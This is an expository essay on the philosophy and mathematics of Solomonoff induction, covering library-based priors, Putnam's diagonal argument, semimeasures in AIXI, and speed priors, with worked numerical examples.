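To make this precise, Ebtekar and colleagues measure how inaccessible a piece of information is by the length of the shortest string that leads to it. The full text of *Hamlet* leads to *Hamlet*, and so does a compressed file if the reader has the right software. On a computer with internet access, a one-line download command is enough, and for someone who owns the play, the words "Text of Hamlet" will do. Ebtekar and colleagues call the information a learner already has its *information vantage point*. A bigger collection of information isn't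 always a better one. In Jorge Luis Borges's imagined library of all possible 410-page books, directions to a particular book would be about as long as the book.

### A universal machine with a library

The construction adds one part to Solomonoff's.

1. Fix a base machine $U$ with two read-only inputs. One is the program, and the other is a tape called the *oracle*.
2. Write everything the learner already has on the oracle tape, and call the contents $q$. For an AI program on a computer, $q$ could be a snapshot of its storage and the web.
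3. Feed the program input with coin flips, and let $M^q(x)$ be the probability that the output starts with $x$:

$$M^q(x)=\Pr\big[U^q(\text{coin flips})\text{ starts with }x\big].$$

The predictor then uses $M^q$ the way Solomonoff's predictor used $M$. A program can look up data in $q$ by its address instead of containing the data itself. Suppose a tide forecast needs a 10,000-bit table and 30 bits of instructions. If the program has to contain the table, it is about 10,030 bits long. If $q$ is a trillion-bit library that includes the table, the address takes about 40 bits and the whole program about 70, so the forecast's prior weight rises from about $2^{-10{,}030}$ to about $2^{-70}$.

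The library can also contain programming languages. If it includes a Python interpreter, the description length of a Python program is the program's own length plus the length of the interpreter's address. Ebtekar and colleagues argue that this settles which description language to use, since the learner can use every language it knows.

### What a rival has to know

The main theorem compares $M^q$ with a rival predictor $\mu_p$, where $p$ is the rival's complete code, including any data stored in it. To state it, we need a measure of how much $p$ contains about the data $x$ that $q$ doesn't. Let $M^{p,q}$ be the universal predictor with both $p$ and $q$ in its library. Then the *algorithmic mutual information* is

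$$MI^q(p:x)=\log_2\frac{M^{p,q}(x)}{M^q(x)},$$

which is the number of bits by which adding $p$ to the library would reduce the predictor's total log loss on $x$. The theorem is that, for every rival and every string of data,

$$\text{regret of }M^q\text{ against }\mu_p\;\le\;MI^q(p:x)+c,$$

where $c$ depends only on the base machine.

The proof uses the fact that once $p$ is in the library, the coin flips have a fixed chance of spelling out the instruction "run the rival whose code is in the library". So $M^{p,q}(x)$ is at least a fixed fraction of $\mu_p(x)$. Replacing $\mu_p(x)$ with $M^{p,q}(x)$ in the regret, $\log_2\big(\mu_p(x)/M^q(x)\big)$, lowers it by at most a constant and gives the mutual information, $\log_2\big(M^{p,q}(x)/M^q(x)\big)$.

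Let $x$ be the answers to a true-or-false exam with 1,000 questions, in which the learner can find no pattern. $M^q$ loses about 1,000 bits. A rival with the answer key loses nothing, and its code contains 1,000 bits of information about the data, as the theorem requires. Another rival's code contains a million random bits unrelated to the exam. The older kind of bound, which uses the length of the rival's code, would allow this rival to beat $M^q$ by a million bits. But its code contains close to zero information about the answers, so the new bound allows it to beat $M^q$ by little more than $c$.

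A second theorem limits the margin by which a cleverly designed rival can win. Suppose a procedure $r$, which can use the library and any number of coin flips, writes the rival's code. On average, this code contains at most $|r|$ bits of information about the data, plus a constant. The bound holds because $M^q$ already includes the programs that run $r$ and then use the code it writes, and random flips begin with $r$ with probability $2^{-|r|}$. The chance that the code contains $k$ bits more than $|r|$ is at most $2^{-k}$, up to a constant factor. For example, if a 50-bit procedure guesses answer keys at random, its chance of producing code with 100 bits of information about the exam is at most about $2^{-50}$, or one in a quadrillion.

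To apply this to human designers, Ebtekar and colleagues assume that physical processes, including those in brains, are computable. A designer's ideas then come from a procedure that runs on what the designer already has, and all of that can go into the library. The comparison also favours $M^q$ by giving it unlimited computing time, and no learner can run it.

### How much the base machine still matters

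A finite library does not produce a mathematically new kind of prior. We can build $q$ into a machine $V$, and the new predictor is then ordinary Solomonoff induction on $V$. Choosing a library is therefore another way of choosing weights, but the choice is justified by what the learner has rather than by the naturalness of a language.

If people can't agree on one language, the library can contain interpreters for all the candidates, which requires a short address for each. Suppose it contains interpreters for languages A and B, with equally long addresses. After a hundred ones, the predictor gives about even odds on the next bit, as the half-and-half agent did. If the library contains only A, and describing B takes many more bits, the predictor predicts another 1. Two learners with different libraries can therefore still make different predictions for bit 101.

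The choice of base machine also leaves some freedom. Ebtekar and colleagues recommend one on which the machines used in their proofs have short interpreters, and they conclude that the specific choice then matters little. This rules out the machine that ignores every program without a million zeros in front. However, a base machine can have short interpreters for all the machines in the proofs and still have a one-bit program for "1 for 100 steps, then 0 forever". If "1 forever" has a six-bit program on it and we leave out all other hypotheses, then after a hundred ones it assigns probability 32/33 to the next bit being 0.

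If bit 101 is a 1, this predictor loses about five bits. The rival "always predict 1" loses almost nothing, so the theorem's constant has to cover the whole loss, and six bits is enough. The choice of base machine therefore has little effect on total loss over a million observations, where six bits are negligible, but it can still determine a particular forecast, such as what comes after a hundred ones.

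### Is the starting knowledge justified?

The theorem doesn't require the contents of the library to be true. Programs can use or ignore $q$, and adding material never raises the total loss by more than a constant. But the contents determine which hypotheses have short programs. If someone's library contains tables about grue things, predictions about grue will have short programs, and the theorem will hold for that person's predictor just as it does for anyone else's.

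Ebtekar and colleagues describe how a learner acquires its library through evolution, education and culture. This history can't show that the library will be useful next time, by their own argument about past problems. They accept that $M^q$ may predict badly, but argue that any method that would do much better contains information the learner has no way to get.

A learner can only choose among the methods it can reach, so this is a reason to use $M^q$, if one could, but not a reason to expect that the sun will rise. The older convergence guarantee was about the world, but it assumed a computable source, and its bound depends on how complex that source is given the library. Ebtekar and colleagues consider that bound weak because a learner's knowledge doesn't limit how complex its surroundings can be. That knowledge does limit which rival methods the learner could build.

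Using a library also requires deciding what belongs in it. A learner can treat its past observations as data to update on, or it can start afresh with the record of them in $q$. Suppose the record is a long run of zeros. If the learner updates on it, the probability that a 1 comes next approaches zero as the run grows. If the record is only in the library, that probability stays above some fixed positive level, however long the run is, because the fresh learner has to do well against rival predictors that are judged only on the new data, and one of them always predicts 1.

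Starting afresh for every task bounds the regret on each task separately, but multiplies the bound on total regret by the number of tasks. Ebtekar and colleagues recommend updating across tasks if the aim is to minimise total loss. So "everything the learner already has" doesn't fix a prior until someone decides what to treat as background and what to treat as evidence.

Making the background explicit has a practical use: it helps designers distinguish a lack of information from a failure to use it. Some image classifiers, for example, tell water birds from land birds by whether there is water behind them. If $M^q$ would make the same mistake when given the same pictures, a better general algorithm won't help, and the designers need to find out what extra information lets people do better, and supply it. If $M^q$ would avoid the mistake, the algorithm could be improved. Nobody can run $M^q$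 to check which case applies, but the distinction is still useful.

### Good forecasts and bad choices

The theorem covers only log loss, which lets a predictor hedge. Ebtekar and colleagues show that it fails when the predictor must guess 0 or 1 and is penalized for each mistake. Suppose each bit in a sequence was no more likely than its opposite under $M^q$. A learner that always guesses the more likely bit under $M^q$, and breaks every tie the wrong way, gets all of the first 1,000 bits wrong. One of the two rules "always 0" and "always 1" gets at least 500 of them right, although neither contains any information about the data.

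Under log loss, the same sequence is not a counterexample to the theorem. $M^q$ loses about one bit per step, as if it were predicting coin flips, while "always 0" has an infinite loss as soon as a 1 appears. No program can print this sequence, even with access to the library, so it may never arise in practice. Ebtekar and colleagues suspect that a bound for other kinds of loss is possible if it also counts information about which programs halt, but they don't prove one.

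An acting agent has a further problem because its choices determine which data it sees. For this reason, Lattimore and Hutter set aside the corresponding no-free-lunch question for optimisation.

A log-loss guarantee does little to protect an agent from a dogmatic prior. The prior adds only a few bits to a predictor's loss, so a base machine with this prior would satisfy the theorem with a slightly larger constant. The agent with two buttons would still never try the right one. Reports of other people pressing it safely wouldn't change this if they were only in the library, because programs can use the library but only observations can lower the probability of the hell hypothesis. The argument from accessibility therefore supports a way of forecasting, but justifying how an agent acts still requires a separate argument about exploration.

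### Conclusions that hold on every machine

Another response is to assert only what holds on every universal machine. Müller does this in *Realism about the external world*, a July 2026 exchange with the philosopher Kelvin McQueen. In his theory, the momentary states of observers are what fundamentally exists, and he represents them as strings of bits. The chance that a given state comes next is its algorithmic probability on a universal machine $U$. $U$ can be any universal machine, but it must stay fixed as more bits arrive.

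Müller uses this to answer a puzzle in cosmology. Some models of the universe contain vast numbers of *Boltzmann brains*, which form out of random fluctuations, with false memories, and usually dissolve at once. If they far outnumber ordinary observers, it may seem that you are probably one of them and about to dissolve. Müller replies that however many such brains there are, your next experience is far more likely to be ordinary than a sudden burst of noise, because an ordinary experience continues the pattern of your past and so allows a shorter description.

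This argument has the same structure as the one about the hundred ones. If a machine has a short program for "your life up to this moment, then noise", the burst of noise is the more probable continuation on that machine. Fixing the machine in advance prevents anyone from choosing it to suit the moment, but some machine fixed in advance will still give the wrong prediction at this moment. Müller answers that the claims are meant for long strings, for which differences between machines become insignificant. He admits that "long" has no exact definition, and compares it to how physics requires a quantity to be "small" enough for an approximation to work. McQueen's objections concern other matters, mainly what the probabilities are probabilities of.

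The restriction becomes more useful if we apply it to a limited group of machines. Suppose a compiler of at most $c$ bits can translate between any two machines that the participants in a discussion would accept. Changing the machine then changes the probability of any string by a factor of at most $2^c$, so it changes the odds between two continuations by a factor of at most $2^{2c}$. If $c$ is 15, odds of $2^{100}$ to 1 on one machine are at least $2^{70}$ to 1 on all the others, so everyone can rely on the conclusion. Odds of $2^{15}$ to 1, like those of agents A and B, can be reversed. The participants still have to agree on which machines to accept, but they can see which of their conclusions depend on the choice among those machines.

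### The prior as an assumption to examine

Sterkenburg returns to the subjectivist view that there is no universal prior. Since no argument can justify a prior's inductive assumptions absolutely, any justification for a conclusion is conditional on them. We can still state the assumptions and ask when they are appropriate. He draws the same lesson from the no-free-lunch results in machine learning.

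For example, Agent B's confident expectation of a switch at step 101 would be reasonable if the data came from a device that sends a 100-bit header before each message, but not if they came from a stuck sensor. Defending B's forecast would therefore require facts about the data source, and neither the elegance of B's language nor the universality of its machine would help.

Sterkenburg also argues that the universal prior gives almost no guidance to people who design learning methods. The usual advice is to approximate it with limited computing time. But for any computable prediction method, we can define a universal machine that, within some time limit, manages to run only that method. Every computable method therefore approximates Solomonoff's method on some machine, so the advice rules none of them out. Any computable approximation also loses the guarantee of learning every computable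 pattern, which was the main reason to want a universal prior. The only advice left is to include as many hypotheses as possible, and he questions whether that required so much mathematics.

Ebtekar and colleagues give a partial answer. Once the base machine and the library are fixed, different methods can have very different regret against $M^q$, so the aim of approximating $M^q$ does favour some of them over others. But a confident forecast about a single bit can fall within the constant in their theorem, as it did at step 101, and the user still has to defend the assumption behind such a forecast directly.

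Subjectivism also has a drawback, which is that coherence doesn't exclude the dogmatic prior. An agent that obeys a pointless policy for fear of hell can therefore be rational by this standard. A subjectivist can object only to the agent's prior, for instance by asking why anyone would give the hell hypothesis a probability of 10/11. Sometimes there is a good answer. For example, the prior for the agent with mentors was openly chosen to deter it from untested actions.

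Any examination of a prior also relies on other beliefs, such as what we know about sensors and message headers, and those beliefs depend on priors too. Subjectivists accept that this regress never reaches a foundation. In practice, a universal prior is also hard to examine. Its assumptions are spread over infinitely many weights that no program can compute exactly, and nobody can tell from the definition of a machine what the prior based on it will predict after a hundred ones. With a smaller class of hypotheses, a designer can list the hypotheses and their weights, and other people can dispute them one by one.

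## Why restrict hypotheses to what a computer can compute

The universal hypothesis class is very broad, but it excludes most infinite sequences of bits because no program computes them. Programs are finite texts, so we can number them, but no numbered list contains every infinite sequence. Updating never raises a weight of zero, so an agent that excludes a sequence can never come to believe in it. The exclusion therefore needs a justification.

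### Two defences of computability

One defence is that if the source of the data is computable, the convergence theorem makes the universal predictor *reliable*, meaning that its forecasts approach the true probabilities. However, Sterkenburg cites a remark by the statistician Mark Schervish that, as far as he knew, nature is not subject to the computability restrictions that apply to statisticians.

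The other defence starts from those restrictions. Any method of prediction that people could write down and carry out is a program. We can therefore treat the hypotheses in a mixture as rival predictors, without assuming that any of them produced the data. The regret bound doesn't require that assumption, so the mixture's total loss never exceeds a rival's by more than a fixed number of bits. In this sense the mixture is optimal, even if no program could generate the data. Sterkenburg compares this defence to Reichenbach's attempt to vindicate induction by showing that it succeeds if any method does.

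Optimality limits only the mixture's total loss. Sterkenburg notes that we cannot also expect the mixture's forecasts to converge to the right bits on every sequence where some rival's forecasts do. Suppose a rival gives the right bit a probability of $t/(t+1)$ at step $t$. Its forecasts approach certainty, but its total loss after $n$ steps is $\log_2(n+1)$, which is about 20 bits after a million steps and grows without limit. The bound therefore allows the mixture to make occasional one-bit mistakes forever.

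### A box that answers halting questions

In a mailing-list post, *is induction unformalizable?*, Dai (2005) challenges the reliability defence with a story. Aliens tell us that some laws of physics are uncomputable, and offer to sell us sealed boxes that solve the *halting problem*, the problem of telling whether any given program will eventually stop. Turing proved that no program can do this for all programs. Scientists test a free sample and find nothing wrong with it, and many people are ready to buy. But the AI that protects Earth from fraud uses a universal prior, which gives the aliens' claim a probability of zero, so it attributes the box's perfect record to chance.

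A larger class of hypotheses has the same problem with more powerful devices. If we allow hypotheses that can consult a halting box, the new prior gives probability zero to a box that solves the halting problem for machines with halting boxes. Dai also considered a prior over everything the language of set theory can describe, but that prior gives probability zero to a device that decides every statement of set theory. *Open Problems Related to Solomonoff Induction* connects this to the logician Alfred Tarski's theorem that a sufficiently strong formal system cannot define truth for its own statements.

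Dai (2009), in *Berry's Paradox and universal distribution*, gives an argument against any precisely defined prior $P$. If a tiny number has a short name, then "the first object, in some fixed order, whose probability under $P$ is below that number" is a short description of an object. A prior that favoured everything with a short description would give this object a higher probability than $P$ does. One reader of *Open Problems* objected that this description doesn't let anyone compute the object. The argument therefore counts against $P$ only if we want a prior to favour things that are easy to describe but impossible to compute.

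The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky answered Dai in 2009 with the optimality defence. In his view, Solomonoff's prior is an attempt to do as well as any computable probability distribution, including those of people who believe in uncomputable things, and it doesn't assume that the universe is computable. Suppose someone trusts the box and expects a program never to stop if the box has said it won't. The box's answers are part of the data, so a program can make the same forecasts as this person. If that program is 200 bits long, the mixture's total loss exceeds the person's by at most about 200 bits, however many questions the box answers. The AI in the story would come to forecast much as if it trusted the box, although its class contains no hypothesis in which the box solves the halting problem. A comment on the LessWrong post *polarized gamma rays and manifest infinity* makes the same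 reply.

Dai accepted this for people whose beliefs are computable probabilities, but pointed out that people can also reason with quantities they cannot compute. Yudkowsky agreed that an uncomputable opponent could defeat an agent's decisions, and asked for a less hostile example. Dai proposed a game based on the *busy beaver* numbers. BB($n$) is the largest finite score that a Turing machine with $n$ states can reach before it stops, and it grows faster than any computable function. The data consist of BB(1) ones and a zero, then BB(2) ones and a zero, then BB(4) ones and a zero, and so on. A bet on 1 always pays $2^{-100}$. A bet on 0 pays 1 if the next bit is 0 and nothing otherwise.

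Someone who knows the rule will always bet on 1, because the runs soon become so long that the tiny payments in each add up to more than 1. A Solomonoff agent gives a zero a probability above $2^{-100}$ at every position with a simple computable description, such as twice the length of the last run, so it bets on 0 there and gets nothing. Once the numbers are large, the real zeros come at positions with no such description, so the agent misses them too. By Dai's reckoning, the agent falls behind without limit, even though "always bet on 1" is a very short program. So in an uncomputable world, the regret bound applies to the mixture's forecasts but not to the choices an agent bases on them.

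### Putnam's diagonal argument

If we defend the restriction to computable hypotheses by saying that people can only use computable methods, then the method we recommend should be computable too. The philosopher Hilary Putnam proved in 1963 that no computable method can be optimal for this class of hypotheses. He was criticizing Carnap's inductive logic, which Putnam described as a design for a learning machine.

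In *Putnam's Diagonal Argument and the Impossibility of a Universal Learning Machine*, Sterkenburg reconstructs a dispute between Carnap and Putnam over which patterns a learning method must be able to learn. Carnap wanted to consider only laws in which each observation depends on a fixed number of observations just before it. He thought no physicist would take seriously a law such as "the objects in prime-numbered positions are red". Putnam replied that scientists could discover this law if it were true, so a method that adequately models theirs must be able to learn it too. He required the same for every computable pattern, required the method itself to be computable, and then showed that no method can meet both requirements.

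The proof takes any computable predictor and builds a sequence that defeats it:

1. Compute the probability the predictor gives to the next bit being 1.
2. If this is more than 1/2, make the next bit 0. Otherwise make it 1.
3. Show the predictor the new bit and repeat.

We can try this on the predictor from Carnap's family with $\gamma=1/2$ and $\lambda=2$. After $k$ ones in $t$ bits, it assigns probability $(k+1)/(t+2)$ to the next bit being 1.

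| Data so far | Forecast for 1 | Next bit | Probability the predictor gave to that bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| 1 | 2/3 | 0 | 1/3 |
| 10 | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| 101 | 3/5 | 0 | 2/5 |
| 1010 | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| 10101 | 4/7 | 0 | 3/7 |

The result is 101010..., an obvious pattern. The predictor never gives the correct next bit a probability above 1/2, so its log loss is at least one bit at every step, while the rule "alternate, starting with 1" has zero loss.

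The same happens to every computable predictor. A program can carry out the three steps, so the sequence is computable, and a rival that prints it has no loss. After $n$ predictions, the predictor's regret against this rival is at least $n$ bits, so no constant bounds the regret.

Adding the missing hypothesis doesn't solve the problem. If we mix Carnap's predictor in equal parts with "alternate, starting with 1", the new predictor learns that pattern quickly. But the mixture is computable too, so the three steps now produce 01 followed by 101010..., on which the mixture does no better than before.

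A mixture over all computable probability distributions learns every computable pattern, so by Putnam's argument it cannot be computable. This is because no program can list all of these distributions without also listing programs that fail to define one. A program may give sensible probabilities for the first million strings and then run forever on the next, and no general test can identify such programs.

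Putnam thought that scientists escape the problem. He suggested using the earliest proposed hypothesis that still fits the data. This method eventually settles on any true computable hypothesis, provided that somebody proposes it. Sterkenburg, building on work by Kevin Kelly and colleagues, replies that this condition hides the difficulty, because a stream of proposals that includes every computable hypothesis is itself uncomputable. If scientists may rely on such a stream, a Bayesian may use it as the hypothesis class, and if neither may rely on it, both fail for the same reason.

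### Enlarging the class

Solomonoff's theory, which Leonid Levin made rigorous around 1970, tries to avoid Putnam's argument by admitting more hypotheses. The idea comes from the theory of computable functions. Suppose a program could list all the computable functions $f_1,f_2,\ldots$ that give an output for every whole number. Then

$$g(n)=f_n(n)+1$$

would be another such function, but it differs from each $f_n$ at the number $n$, so it is not on the list. No program can therefore produce the list. If we also admit functions that run forever on some inputs, the contradiction disappears. The function $g$ can now be on the list, say as number $k$, because $f_k(k)$ may simply never produce an output.

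Levin did the same for probabilities. A probability assignment is *semicomputable* if a program can approximate each of its values from below, with estimates that never decrease and converge to the right number. The universal prior $M$ is an example, because we can run all programs in parallel and add $2^{-|p|}$ to the estimate of $M(x)$ whenever some program $p$ has printed the string $x$. Every estimate is a lower bound on $M(x)$, but we never learn how far below $M(x)$ it is.

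A program can list all the semicomputable semimeasures. A suitably weighted mixture of them is also semicomputable, so it belongs to the same class. The mixture has bounded regret against every member of the class, and it seems to be the same kind of method as its rivals. If so, Putnam's two requirements would be compatible once "computable" is replaced with "semicomputable".

But a predictor needs forecasts for the next bit, and these are ratios, $M(x1)/M(x)$, which can fall or rise as we refine our estimates, even though the estimates of $M(x)$ and $M(x1)$ themselves never fall. Suppose our estimates are 1/2 for $M(x)$ and 3/8 for $M(x1)$, so the forecast is 0.75. Then a two-bit program finishes printing $x0$, which raises the estimate for $M(x)$ to 3/4 and lowers the forecast to 0.5. Later a three-bit program finishes printing $x1$, which raises the estimates to 7/8 and 1/2 and the forecast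 to 0.57.

Leike and Hutter (2015) proved in *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* that these forecasts are limit-computable but not semicomputable. We can stop the calculation at any time and take the current answer, which will be close to the right one if the program has run long enough, but we cannot tell how long that is.

Sterkenburg's simpler proof is a version of Putnam's. Suppose a program could approximate the forecasts from below. We could then build a sequence as follows.

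1. Imagine the data continuing with ones, and compute ever better estimates of the forecasts along the way. Since "ones from here on" is a computable pattern, the predictor must learn it, so at some point an estimate rises above 1/2.
2. Because estimates from below never fall, the true forecast for a 1 at that point is also above 1/2. Extend the sequence with ones up to there, and then add a 0.
3. Return to step 1.

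This sequence is computable and contains infinitely many zeros, but the predictor predicts a 1 every time the next symbol is a zero. That contradicts the theorem that the predictor's forecasts converge on every computable sequence.

Relaxing the standard again to accept limit-computable methods does not help, because the mixture then has to compete with all limit-computable predictors. For any such predictor, Putnam's original construction produces a limit-computable sequence on which it fails. Sterkenburg shows that the same happens at every higher level of uncomputability, so no such level contains a predictor that is optimal among all the predictors at that level.

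It is also unclear how anyone would use a limit-computable predictor. At some point the user has to stop calculating and announce a forecast. If a program decides when to stop, the whole procedure is computable, and some simple rival defeats it. If no program could make that decision, the method is as unavailable to us as a device that solves the halting problem.

Defenders can argue that Solomonoff's prior is still the best compromise, since it learns every computable pattern and is only slightly uncomputable. Sterkenburg answers that one could just as well call it unsatisfactory on both counts. If we no longer require a computable method, we could use the mixture over all computable probability distributions, which has proper probabilities and rests on a more natural assumption about the source of the data. Semimeasures were admitted to keep Solomonoff's predictor within its own hypothesis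 class, but its forecasts fall outside that class.

### What the missing probability means

The larger class also includes semimeasures, whose probabilities can sum to less than one. After some string, for example, a semimeasure might give 0 a probability of 0.5 and 1 a probability of 0.3, leaving 0.2 unassigned. No program can filter out the hypotheses with this defect, so an agent that uses the class needs some interpretation of the missing probability.

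*Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Martin, Everitt and Hutter, 2016) interprets the missing probability as the agent's estimate of the probability that it is about to die, meaning that it receives no more percepts and takes no more actions. The paper proves that, for an agent that maximises reward, dying is equivalent to entering a state with a reward of 0 forever. The agent's behaviour therefore depends on where zero lies on the reward scale. If the probabilities sum to 1, adding the same amount to every reward does not change its behaviour. If some probability is missing, an agent whose rewards are all positive avoids certain death, and one whose rewards are all negative seeks it.

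They also show that AIXI grows more confident of surviving the longer it lives, regardless of the true danger. Each new percept is evidence against the hypotheses that predicted it would have died by then, so its estimated probability of death, given the actions it actually takes, goes to zero. AIXI may still expect to die if it acts differently.

Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, know of no strong argument that the missing probability tends to match a real chance of death, and they suggest treating it as ignorance. In the example, the hypothesis leaves the last 0.2 unassigned, so the probability of a 1 could be anything from 0.3 to 0.5. The semimeasure then represents a set of probability distributions, one for each way of filling the gap. The agent can choose an action using the Choquet integral, which gives each action's expected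 value under the least favourable distribution in the set.

In AIXI's usual setting, with rewards of 0 or more, the two readings agree, because the worst way to fill the gap is with zero rewards forever. They differ if the lowest possible reward isn't 0. Wyeth and Hutter describe an environment in which action 1 always brings a reward of 1. Action 2 brings a reward of 2 with probability 1/2; otherwise the environment produces nothing at that step or any later one. The discount factors are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on.

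| Reading of the missing probability | Always action 1 | Always action 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Death | 1 | 2/3 |
| Ignorance, worst case | 1 | 4/3 |

Under the death reading, the agent gets nothing after the environment stops producing output, so it prefers action 1. Under the ignorance reading, it assumes the interaction continues with the lowest possible reward, which is 1, so it prefers action 2. If we subtract 3 from every reward, the values in the death row become $-2$ and $-1/3$, and the preference reverses. In the ignorance row, each value falls by 3, and the preference stays the same.

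Wyeth and Hutter call their study exploratory. They note that ignorance alone doesn't justify assuming the worst, and that a well-founded way of redistributing the missing probability might be better. The usual method, due to Solomonoff, scales up the forecasts until they sum to one, so 0.5 and 0.3 become 0.625 and 0.375. Leike and Hutter note that the scaled prior predicts just as well as $M$. But it is no longer semicomputable even for whole strings, so it lacks the property that justified the larger class. Removing every program that eventually stops printing is worse, because on some universal machines the resulting prior is not even limit-computable.

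Sterkenburg doubts that the missing probability stands for anything, because semimeasures entered the theory for a technical reason. The theory is also supposed to handle any prediction problem by encoding it in bits, so he suggests that if the data could really end, that possibility could be encoded in the sequence too.

### A dilemma for approximations

Solomonoff's method faces two main objections, and its defenders have a standard answer to each. The first objection is that the prior depends on the choice of language. Defenders answer that universal predictors with different reference machines converge to each other with probability one. The second objection is that nobody can compute the prior. Defenders answer that computable programs can approximate it. As Sterkenburg reports, the philosopher Sven Neth argued in 2023 that defenders cannot give both answers at once.

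The convergence theorem needs predictors that give positive probability to every computable sequence, and Putnam's argument shows that no computable predictor does. A computable predictor gives the first $n$ bits of the sequence built to defeat it a probability of at most $2^{-n}$, which shrinks to zero. Another computable predictor may include that sequence among its hypotheses. On 101010..., for instance, Carnap's predictor gives forecasts ever closer to 1/2, while its mixture with the alternating hypothesis approaches certainty, so the two disagree forever even on a very simple sequence.

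We can rely on convergence to remove the influence of the language only for an ideal predictor that no person or machine can run. When we approximate that predictor, the influence may never disappear, and the choice of approximation can also cause lasting disagreement, even between people who use the same language.

One could make the approximations converge by accepting only those that rule out the same sequences. But each approximation gives some computable sequence a probability of zero, so the whole group would have to rule out that sequence in advance. The predictors would then agree because they share an assumption about the world that goes beyond computability, which a universal prior was meant to avoid. One could instead say that the agent really believes the uncomputable prior, and that the approximation is only a tool for estimating it. It is hard to see what would make this true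 of a physical agent, since all its forecasts and actions come from the approximation.

### The gold standard

Solomonoff wrote in 1997 that algorithmic probability can serve as "a kind of 'gold standard'" for induction systems despite being incomputable. Sterkenburg compares this to ideal epistemology, which studies norms, such as having consistent beliefs about everything, that no real reasoner can satisfy but that people can try to approach. Leike and Hutter regard a theoretical solution as useless unless a program can at least approximate it in the limit. Solomonoff's forecasts meet this condition. If we fix a machine and cap the number of steps its programs may run, we get a computable predictor whose forecasts approach the ideal ones as we raise the cap.

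One objection is that every computable method approximates Solomonoff's on some machine. For example, take a universal machine that runs Carnap's predictor if its program starts with 0. If the program starts with 1, the machine idles for a trillion steps and then behaves like an ordinary universal machine. If programs are limited to fewer than a trillion steps, the approximation on this machine is exactly Carnap's predictor, which cannot learn that 101010... alternates.

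Sterkenburg applies this to the suggestion that machine learning research is gradually approaching Solomonoff's ideal. Whatever methods researchers had developed, we could find a machine on which those methods approximated the ideal, so we learn nothing about the field from the suggestion. Some researchers may have found the ideal inspiring, but he regards that as a question for psychology.

Even on a fixed machine, the theory ranks approximations only in the limit. It doesn't determine whether limited computing time should go to many short runs or a few long ones, and those choices can produce predictors that learn different patterns.

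## Priors that penalise or limit running time

Solomonoff's prior gives a program the same weight whether it prints its output in a second or in a trillion years. Nobody can compute this prior, because a program that has printed nothing so far may still print the data later. If slow programs get less weight, we can stop running a program once it can no longer contribute much. The prior then becomes computable, although computing it may still take far too long.

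### Trading bits for steps

Levin's measure of complexity counts a program's running time as well as its length. If $t(p,x)$ is the number of steps that program $p$ takes to print $x$, then

$$Kt(x)=\min_p\{|p|+\log_2 t(p,x)\}.$$

Doubling a program's running time adds one bit to its total penalty. A 20-bit program that takes $2^{40}$ steps, about a trillion, has a total penalty of 60 bits, the same as a 50-bit program that takes about a thousand steps.

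Unlike Kolmogorov complexity, $Kt$ is computable. A program that contains $x$ and prints it gives an upper bound of $k$ bits on $Kt(x)$. Any program that achieves a lower value is shorter than $k$ bits and takes fewer than $2^k$ steps, so we can find the minimum by running every program shorter than $k$ bits for $2^k$ steps.

Jürgen Schmidhuber's *Algorithmic Theories of Everything* (2000) adapted a search method of Levin's into a procedure called FAST, which runs all programs in phases. In phase $i$, every program $p$ of at most $i$ bits gets $2^{i-|p|}$ steps. In phase 3, for example, the two one-bit programs get four steps each, the four two-bit programs get two each, and the eight three-bit programs get one each. A program $p$ that takes $t(p,x)$ steps to print $x$ does so in phase $i$ if $|p|+\log_2 t(p,x)$ is at most $i$. Strings therefore appear roughly in order of $Kt$.

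### Two speed priors

Schmidhuber turned FAST into a prior by postulating that the total probability of everything the most efficient method can't compute within $t$ steps is inversely proportional to $t$. The resulting *speed prior* of a string $x$ is the probability that the following procedure produces output that starts with $x$.

1. Toss a coin until it lands heads. If this takes $i$ tosses, set a time limit of $2^i$ steps.
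2. Run the universal machine. Whenever it asks for another bit of its program, toss the coin to supply one, and halve the time limit.
3. Stop when the number of steps exceeds the limit.

Suppose a 10-bit program takes 1,024 steps to print $x$. Reading the program halves the limit ten times, so the limit has to start at $2^{20}$ or more, which has probability $2^{-19}$. The coin also has to supply the right ten bits, which has probability $2^{-10}$. The program therefore adds about $2^{-29}$ to the prior of $x$.

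Filan, Hutter and Leike (2016), in *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors*, show that a program's contribution is always about $2^{-2|p|}/t(p,x)$, up to a constant factor. Length counts twice, because each bit costs a coin toss and also halves the time limit. They propose a variant in which it counts once:

$$S_{Kt}(x)=\sum_{p}\frac{2^{-|p|}}{t(p,x)},$$

where the sum runs over the programs that make the output start with $x$. The table compares the weights of two programs that print the same data.

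| Prior | 10 bits, $2^{30}$ steps | 25 bits, $2^{10}$ steps |
|---|---|---|
| Solomonoff | $2^{-10}$ | $2^{-25}$ |
| Schmidhuber | $2^{-50}$ | $2^{-60}$ |
| Filan and colleagues | $2^{-40}$ | $2^{-35}$ |

The first two priors favour the shorter program, and the third favours the faster one. Schmidhuber's postulate doesn't determine which speed prior is right. *The New AI*, a later overview of the same work, words the postulate as "at most inversely proportional", and Filan and colleagues prove that their prior meets this condition too. Anyone using a speed prior must therefore choose both a language and how many extra steps count the same as one extra bit of program length.

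### What a speed prior can learn

Filan and colleagues prove a loss bound for their prior that covers every source *estimable in polynomial time*. A source is estimable in polynomial time if some program can assign probabilities to strings of length $n$ in a number of steps bounded by a power of $n$, such as $n^3$, and these probabilities never fall below a fixed fraction of the true ones.

1. A program that can compute a source's probabilities can also decode short descriptions of its data. It divides the interval from 0 to 1 into pieces whose lengths are the probabilities of the strings, and any number inside a piece identifies the string. A string of probability $\mu(x)$ then needs about $\log_2(1/\mu(x))$ bits.
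2. Decoding takes polynomial time. If it takes $n^3$ steps, the prior of $x$ is at least $\mu(x)/n^3$, up to a constant factor.
3. Taking logarithms, the predictor's expected log loss exceeds that of the true source by at most $3\log_2 n$ bits, plus a constant.

Over a million observations, $3\log_2 n$ is about 60 bits. Solomonoff's predictor has only the constant.

The result extends to other measures of error, such as the number of wrong guesses. If $L_\mu$ is the expected loss of a predictor that knows the source, and $L_S$ is that of the speed-prior predictor, then

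$$L_S-L_\mu\le 2D_n+2\sqrt{L_\mu D_n},$$

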